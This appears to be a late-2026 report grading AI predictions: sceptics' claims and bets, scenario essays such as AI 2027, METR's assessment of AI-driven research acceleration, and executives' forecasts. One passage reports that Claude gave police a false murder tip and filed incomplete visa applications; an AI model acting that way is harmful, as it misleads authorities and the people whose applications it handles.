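Sceptics have often claimed both that a method has a flaw, such as inventing facts, and that it will stop improving. The first claim stays true as long as the errors continue, even if later systems do so much better that the second proves false. For example, a system that makes mistakes on 1% of steps will finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises that to about 90%, but the system will still make a mistake in nearly two out of three 1,000-step tasks.

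### Marcus's wall

Marcus described deep learning as a technique for recognising patterns, which works well only on cases that resemble the examples a network learned from. He mentioned a Tesla that failed to recognise a person standing in the road with a stop sign. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also given GPT-3 a story in which somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

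In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported "scaling laws", under which language models improve predictably as they grow and learn from more data. Marcus objected that these laws measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He also warned that the laws were only observations, like Moore's law, and could stop holding. He thought larger models might already be reaching diminishing returns on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

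His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules on which ordinary software runs. (Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the AI of the 1960s for relying on such rules.) He cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game whose dungeon changes every time, in which a rule-based program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. The result was good evidence about the programs of 2021, but it couldn't show how quickly deep-learning programs would improve.

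Marcus gave no date or score, but his argument implied that newer networks would not get much better at reasoning. In July 2025 several AI models, including ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Few mathematicians had expected such good results so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). No system has yet met the standard of truthfulness Marcus wanted, because even the best models sometimes make things up.

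Marcus has stood by the essay. Two years later, he wrote in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he "would absolutely raise the same concerns". He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI.

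This narrower claim is easier to defend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) lists four sources of recent progress that he says have all kept working: training on more text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), giving models more time to think, and software that lets them act as agents. Only the first is what most people meant by scaling in 2022. Many systems now also use rule-based tools, such as programs that check proofs, much as Marcus had recommended. But his title was about deep learning, and the systems that improved are still deep neural networks. Anyone who took the title literally would have expected far less progress over the next four years than there was.

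### Chomsky and the stubborn John

The linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues went further than Marcus. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay of 8 March, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that language models have "ineradicable defects" that more training would not remove. They called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". People, they argued, learn from small amounts of information and look for explanations, so they can work out what could not be the case as well as what probably is. Chomsky and his co-authors allowed that general AI might arrive one day, but saw no sign of it in these programs.

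They gave one example that anyone could test. They thought a language model might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that people can't reason with John. GPT-4, which OpenAI released six days later, reads the sentence correctly.

Their point about explanation is harder to test. AI systems proved many open theorems in 2026, which they couldn't have done by repeating the most common answer, because nobody had written the answers down. But in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reported that mathematicians had learned little from one of the most famous of these proofs. Chomsky's defenders can fairly reply that finding a proof is different from explaining why a theorem is true. The essay was also right about data, since children learn to talk from tens of millions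 of words and language models train on trillions.

### Four public bets

Bets are better evidence than essays because both sides agree on the test beforehand. In each of these four, the sceptic bet that AI would not reach a stated level by a stated date.

| Sceptic | Opponent | What AI had to do | Sceptic's stake | Opponent's stake | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitor, a blog reader | Scott Alexander | Draw three of five complicated scenes correctly by June 2025 | $100 | $100 | Vitor lost |
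| Bryan Caplan | Matthew Barnett | Get As on five of six economics midterms by January 2029 | $500 | $500 | Open, with Caplan likely to lose |
| Daniel Litt | Tamay Besiroglu | Write top-level mathematics papers on its own by 2030 | $750 | $250 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
| Gary Marcus | Miles Brundage | Do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027 | $2,000 | $20,000 | Open |

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made his bet in June 2022, soon after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2 could draw the things a user asked for but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research. Vitor thought that truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

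Alexander and his opponent agreed on five prompts for their bet. One asked for an image in the style of stained glass, showing a woman in a library. A raven holding a key in its beak had to be perched on her shoulder. A model would produce ten images for each prompt, and at least one had to be right in every detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that Alexander claimed victory after three months, but professional image labellers accepted only one of the five scenes. In January 2024 they accepted two. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try, and the agreed judge ruled for Alexander.

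The enthusiasts had also expected progress too soon. Alexander's "few months" turned out to be about three years. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy the labellers during 2023. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.81.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the building of wholes from parts. Alexander's own post supports Marcus on this point, since ChatGPT still made mistakes when asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline and a raven holding a key. But Vitor's argument that drawing the five scenes would require general intelligence was still wrong, because ChatGPT 4o drew them and was nowhere near general intelligence.

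### How Caplan's winning policy failed

The economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!* (January 2023), he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, bet against him.

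GPT-4 came out in March and scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which earned an A and tied the fourth-highest mark in the class. In Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted to surprise "and no small dismay". He first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on his blog post about the exam. But *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that later that year GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on a midterm he had newly written, when 50 was enough for an A.

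In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had also marked the first exam and was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. His caution was sensible, since scores varied greatly with the questions. In April 2023 the economist Steven Landsburg reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that the model scored 4 out of 90 on his harder exam. Models have since improved so much that Caplan's position looks hopeless. A prediction market listed beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave him a 7% chance of winning.

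Caplan's policy of betting against bold claims works well when things usually stay much the same. One of his earlier wins, described by Econlib, concerned an official education statistic, which is a kind of figure that seldom changes much from year to year. Language models, however, were improving very fast. The D that Caplan treated as a measure of how good AI was was also a sign of this speed, because four years earlier no program could have written exam answers worth marking.

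Caplan also applied a 95% base rate for technologies that disappoint their promoters to a bet about exam marks. A chatbot could get straight As and still disappoint employers. One of his readers warned at the time that passing exams had no clear economic value. His later bet fits his argument better. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agreed to pay $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and to receive $1,000 otherwise.

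Even if 95% was right, Caplan should have expected to lose sometimes. A 95% chance of winning each bet gives only about a 31% chance of winning 23 in a row, which was his record by his own count. The policy can make money overall despite a loss on AI, but it is much less useful for deciding what to study or where to invest because, as another reader told him, a person who always predicts "no" will miss every transformative technology.

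Caplan and Litt's opponents, Barnett and Besiroglu, had themselves made a joint bet on slow progress in AI. Barnett later conceded that his timelines had been "simply too long".

### Mathematics and "pure fantasy"

Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made his bet in March 2025 with Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu would win if AI, working on its own and at a cost comparable to a human expert's, wrote number theory papers that Litt judged as good as those in the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals. Litt offered three-to-one odds, which made sense only if he thought Besiroglu had less than a 25% chance of winning.

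By February 2026, Litt expected to lose his bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, although the Annals had not yet accepted a paper by AI. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explained that he had expected models to do mathematics more like people do. He had assumed that a system able to write one Annals paper could write any of them. The models were still good at only a small part of what mathematicians do, but their extensive knowledge often made up for the skills they lacked.

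In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Most AI researchers would have sided with Marcus, since they expected such progress to take decades. The main results came within about sixteen months, and Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who got it right.

- In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing belief about a problem posed in 1946, on how to place points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called this "clearly impressive".
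- In July an Anthropic model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that had been open since 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reported that others had verified the result by the next morning.
- In September OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. This was one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed to qualify only through a controversial loophole.
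- In October OpenAI released 372 papers of new results, as Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes.
- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the following day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

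AI has therefore solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and Marcus was wrong to dismiss the forecast. This success doesn't make Schmidt a reliable forecaster of AI. Earlier in 2025, according to SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, he had predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, which did not happen. Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, reported that he also thought it reasonable to expect "specialized AI savants in every field within five years", which could still happen by 2030.

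In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) asked how far the results of the October release would carry over to other subjects. OpenAI had not described its procedure or said how often the model failed. Marcus thought the system could be either a real step towards general AI or a clever use of proof-checking software "with no generality whatsoever".

His question is a good one, because mathematics suits unreliable systems unusually well. If only one in a hundred independent attempts at a proof succeeds, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success, and software can find it by checking them all. No program can check a biography or a business plan in the same way. But Schmidt's forecast was about mathematics, so Marcus's reply to it was still wrong, regardless of doubts about other subjects.

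In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago many of his colleagues said the time to start worrying would be when AI solved a Millennium problem. He complains that sceptics keep changing the test, denying that AI will do something and then saying that nobody ever doubted it. Part of this criticism applies to the more than 150 professors who signed the Leiden Declaration in June 2026. They warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, and its largest mathematical results followed within five months. Their other warning, reported by Mind Matters, was against treating mathematical success as a measure of general reasoning, and it still holds.

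### Where the sceptics have been right

Marcus has done much better when he has bet against early dates for general AI. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Musk never replied. The date passed with AI systems still failing at many things that ordinary adults do easily. Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa had made a similar offer in 2022, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, against Musk's expectation of general AI by 2029. That prediction remains undecided.

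Sceptics were also right that GPT-5 would fall short of its publicity. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had compared it to an expert with a doctorate, but it disappointed many users in August 2025. Fortune (2025) listed that disappointment among signs of a possible bubble, along with heavy spending on data centres. The disappointment was a fair judgement of the product but very poor evidence that progress was ending, since AI solved a Millennium problem thirteen months later.

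Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is the most demanding of the four. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they signed on 30 December 2024. AI must do eight of these ten things, to the satisfaction of judges they both accept:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
2. answer questions about a new novel reliably
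3. write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
7. write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize
8. write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize
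10. turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

People may give AI little or no help with the books, screenplays and discoveries. For Brundage to win, AI must do at least eight of the ten tasks, so if the judges reject the books and the screenplays, it must do all the others. Early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Yet Metaculus users thought AI was 99% likely to be able to answer questions about novels reliably before 2030, and 90% likely to be able to convert proofs, so they expected AI to manage some of the tasks well before it could do all of them.

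The stakes are weak evidence of how sure either man was, because both promised to donate their money whatever happened, and the winner only gets to choose the charity. Judged by the money alone, Brundage needed a 91% chance of winning for the bet to be worth making.

*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2 September 2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". That is probably too harsh on the task of converting proofs, given the 17 million lines of checkable mathematics that followed in November, although the amended terms require success on all 20 papers. The Riemann proof may not satisfy the ninth task, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude and the judges would have to count mathematics as science.

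Several of the easier tasks require almost perfect accuracy, and AI systems still make errors. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and had submitted incomplete visa applications through a government website, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Marcus predicts that in 2029 "pure" language models will still invent facts and make stupid errors, and that human experts will still far outclass AI in many jobs (Manifold, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*). The prediction about pure language models will be hard to refute, because one bad answer could count in its favour and companies increasingly combine the models with other tools.

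The economic effects have been slow too. Marcus cites estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that show weak American productivity growth. AI Forecast Ledger also cites an October 2026 report that coding agents had led programmers to produce more code but not release more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. Better models could worsen that bottleneck by writing code faster than anyone can read it. But sceptics were not the only ones who expected a slow start. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, as did most of the other forecasters he examined.

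## Scenario essays and AI company leaders' forecasts since 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who joined OpenAI the following year, published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He predicted that by 2026 AI products would be earning money and exciting investors but would not yet have sped up world economic growth. Two longer essays followed, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in 2024 and *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four others, in 2025. All three tie far more details to specific dates than most essays do, so people have been able to grade them as events unfold.

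### A history written in advance

Kokotajlo wrote a plausible history of 2022, assumed it had all happened, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. With this method, a writer has to explain how one event leads to the next, but an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

| Kokotajlo's claim in 2021 | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies turn large language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | 2022 | ChatGPT came out in November |
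| The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | 2023 | Sam Altman put GPT-4's cost at more than $100 million |
| The largest training run uses about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations | 2024 | Outside estimates for the largest known models were close to this |
| The hype begins to fade | 2024 | It kept growing |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of online players in 2022 |
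| AI assistants do serious work, but world growth does not speed up | 2026 | Right so far |

His predictions about the technology were very accurate. His clearest failure was predicting that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological territories. AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The enthusiasts of the 1990s were also more accurate about products than about politics.

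The essay gave no probabilities for these events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. But it gave a coherent account of five years, and most of its technical outline was right. Its author wrote it before he had any inside knowledge of a leading AI company. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites Asterisk magazine's review of Kokotajlo's early forecasts as a reason to take people who share his views seriously.

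### Tenfold a year

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. The essay extrapolates the growth of "effective compute", which he defined as the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He estimated that each was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year.

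In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, with a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, with a clever high-school student. He expected another jump of the same size by about 2027 and called it "strikingly plausible" that models would then be able to do an AI researcher's job. He also counted on "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it a computer to work on. Once companies could run millions of automated researchers, he expected them to make a decade of progress in a year or less.

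People can measure growth in computing power, but nobody has a scale on which a preschooler, a high-school student and a researcher are equally far apart. The trend could therefore continue exactly as he drew it, and his date could still be wrong. Kurzweil had made a similar jump from computing power to human ability.

Nathan Delisle audited the growth rates in June 2025 and found them roughly supported, though individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line. Jamie Harris evaluated the whole essay in March 2026. A third evaluator, who keeps a public scorecard, gave these verdicts in mid-2026.

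| Aschenbrenner's claim | Evidence by mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at office work by 2025–26 | About 83% on one test of such work | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Delisle's audit | On track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | Spending ahead of his projections | Exceeded |
| Open-source models fade | Chinese models three to six months behind, at a fraction of the price | Wrong |
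| Models do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Strong at coding, but no research done alone from start to finish | Open |
| The US government starts its own project to build such AI by 2027–28 | Growing involvement, no project | Open |

The scorecard's owner disclosed that Claude had done much of the research and drafting. "On track" is also a weak verdict, because it describes a forecast that hasn't come due. Harris did not count revenue in Aschenbrenner's favour, because Aschenbrenner had sketched about $100 billion a year and the most generous figure Harris could find in March 2026 was about $60 billion.

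Aschenbrenner predicted that open-source models would fade, but they have stayed close behind the best private ones. This mistake affects the essay's advice that American companies guard their methods like military secrets so that the United States keeps a lasting lead. If a rival can download a nearly equal model a few months later, secrecy gains only those months. As one reader pointed out, though, the very best models are still private, and investors evidently think this is worth a lot.

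### AI 2027 and its schedule

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, the blogger who had bet on image generators. It consists of a story with a choice of endings and numerical forecasts in the appendices, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the story, a fictional American company automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year.

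| Claim in *AI 2027* | Date in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sold as personal assistants struggle to find users | Mid-2025 | Right |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 65% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer | Mid-2025 | About 62% in late September, on a revised version |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
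| Its revenue runs at $18 billion a year | 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A model is expert at finding security flaws in software | Early 2027 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 |

Two members of the team, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded most of these predictions themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They measured each result with a pace-of-progress multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 0.5 means that events are moving half as fast as the scenario predicted.

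On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the best score at the start was 72%, and the team predicted a rise of 13 percentage points by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points. Dividing 2.5 by 13 gives a multiplier of about 0.19.

The measured pace of progress depends heavily on which scores one accepts. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used results in which a model tries each problem several times and software picks the best attempt. One commenter calculated that these scores had risen 12 points in six months, while the team had predicted 15 points in five. That is two points a month instead of three, or 0.67 times the predicted pace. The commenter also doubted that such scores should count at all, partly because nobody knew how many attempts the model had made.

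In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo combined their multipliers and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over categories gave combined figures from 58% to 66%. Giving every prediction equal weight gave a mean of 75%, which they considered a worse guide. By July, they had raised the main estimate to about 75% after more data came in.

The dramatic part of the story begins in January 2027, 21 months after the essay came out. At 65% of the essay's pace, those 21 months become 32 and the start moves to the end of 2027, while at 75% they become 28 and it moves to August 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo said they expected further delay, because they thought companies could not keep increasing their computing power and staff so quickly. Allowing for this, they expected the period from automated coding to superintelligence to fall between mid-2028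 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure combined measures as different as revenue, data centres and test scores. The scenario depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and progress on that measure was only about 17% of the predicted level. The team later concluded that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed, so its starting point was too high. It had also published an incorrect graph of coding ability. Actual progress was 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but 1.04 times the pace in the model the graph was supposed to show.

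An independent tracker gives a broader but rougher assessment. About a year after publication, it classed 14 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. By that count, 27 of 53 (51%) were on time or better. Leaving out the last two groups raises the share to 27 of 31 (87%), but that figure may be too high because late predictions could be classed as "emerging". The tracker's owner noticed that predictions about security and government tended to come true before predictions about ability, with the Mythos model about a year early.

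### The most likely year and the middle year

*AI 2027* described its authors' modal forecast, meaning the single most likely date. Lifland explained in a comment on the October check-in that the scenario was close to most of the team's modes, around 2027 or 2028, and faster than their medians, the dates with equal chances on either side.

A story in which every step takes its most likely time can be shorter than the average outcome, because delays can be much longer than time savings. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has a 40% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking six. The story would last ten months, but the project would take 28 months on average. Lifland said the team had mostly chosen what felt most likely at each point, while adjusting the story to keep it plausible as a whole.

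Progress therefore fell behind the scenario roughly as its authors expected, and treating 65% as a failing mark holds them to a forecast they didn't make. But many readers took the year in the title as a prediction. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an attempt to measure whether AI was speeding up AI development at one of the leading companies. It was the closest anyone had come to testing I. J. Good's 1965 argument that better machines would design better machines.

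METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power and hiring. Their public analysis relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

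Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it. But METR judged that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, which people still led.

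Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than its rivals' models.

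A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.)

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
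2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the output then takes nine times the labour, so the range is four to nine.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and they are now getting through them faster. Keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month, so Cotra puts the present figure at about ten.

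Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and the square root in the second step is an assumption. In an earlier note, METR (July 2026) applied the same rule to coding alone. METR calculated that if researchers had spent half their time coding and now produced eight times as much code, their total output would have risen by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

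### Back to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI 2027 team changed its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would (1 plus four-fifths of the increase from 1 to 1.9). They calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, which had looked the worst in February.

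Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of those the team made in August, gave a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score. It would also mean that the team's largest recorded error was an underestimate, after two years in which people had called the team alarmist.

The new forecasts concern two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if it could employ the best in the world. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually every mental task. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the first milestone would be reached before 2029. Now every member of the team expects it in 2027, and they give the second a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. These dates assume that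 nobody deliberately slows development, although the team is urging companies and governments to slow it.

They reached the date for the automated researcher by several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
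| Extend the trend in how much extra help each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the team's older model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is only limited reassurance, because they draw largely on the same company's data over the same short period. The earliest date also comes from the least reliable method, which keeps only the older model's runs that match the present situation. That situation was very unlikely under the older model, so the method relies on rare cases from a model that has just failed. Also requiring the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May gave later dates. The team investigated what had gone wrong in the model but could not reach a strong conclusion.

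### What a faster pace leaves open

Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but grew uneasy about what people were inferring from them (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). His main objection is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. A system could be very good at improving language models and still lack the data to become the best lawyer, biologist or manager. People who expect a long wait usually expect it to come after AI research is automated, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds.

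Tadepalli also suspects computing power explains more of the acceleration than METR allowed for. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train finished models. But companies also use computing power to test ideas, and researchers who can run more experiments will make faster progress even if AI does none of the work.

The switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, is another possible cause. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of these models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the switch alone could make recent progress look 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as the baseline. This estimate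 is probably too high, because reasoning models also caused a sudden jump in scores during the baseline period. METR accepts that causes other than AI played a part in late 2025, but the evidence for its 80% guess is among the material that Anthropic removed.

Good's argument depended on how much each improvement helps with the next, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides that question into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research group Forethought, now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but his view of the other two has changed only slightly. Extra labour has clearly helped so far, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling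 can't show whether that limit exists. He thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

Others accept most of the evidence and still give later dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had expected the acceleration, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that people are treating superintelligence next year as the default when it is only a possibility. In a debate in late November, Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. His opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, put it at about 20%, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

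The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts is smaller than it sounds. If an explosion happens before 2029, Erdil's Brier penalty would be 0.64 and Kokotajlo's at most 0.25. If it doesn't, Erdil's would be 0.04 and Kokotajlo's at least 0.25. One outcome isn't enough to tell which of them reasons better. Their forecasts for 2027 may be more useful because anybody will be able to check them. Erdil, for example, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

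### Code, agents and the smartest person

The heads of AI companies have made shorter predictions, usually in interviews and blog posts. Their wording decides most of the grades.

| Forecast | Deadline | At the deadline | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | True of many teams at Anthropic, false of programmers in general | Probably true at Anthropic; about half of new code at Google |
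| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" | December 2025 | Many programmers used agents, with little visible effect on most companies | True of some AI companies, doubtful for most others |
| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be "smarter than any single human next year" | December 2025 | Wrong | Still wrong, though AI surpasses nearly everyone at mathematics |

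Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Most listeners assumed he meant everyone's, and if so, the forecast was clearly wrong in September 2025. In October he said it had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers, then added that it applied to many teams but not all. He had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, which had not happened by March 2026.

The later figures support the narrower reading. If Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code as before, and each still writes as much by hand, then AI writes seven-eighths of it, or about 88%. They presumably write less by hand now, so the share is probably higher. But this measures only lines of code, and programmers also spend much of their time deciding what to build and checking whether it works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims, more cautiously, that the company is handing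 a growing share of AI development to AI systems but cannot yet leave them to develop their own successors.

Altman's forecast contains the word "may", so strictly speaking nothing could have refuted it. The first half, about agents, came true for programmers. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of more than $500 million. Office workers were slower to take up general-purpose agents, as AI 2027 had predicted for that year. The second half, about companies' output, was about a year early for the AI companies and remains unproven for most of the economy.

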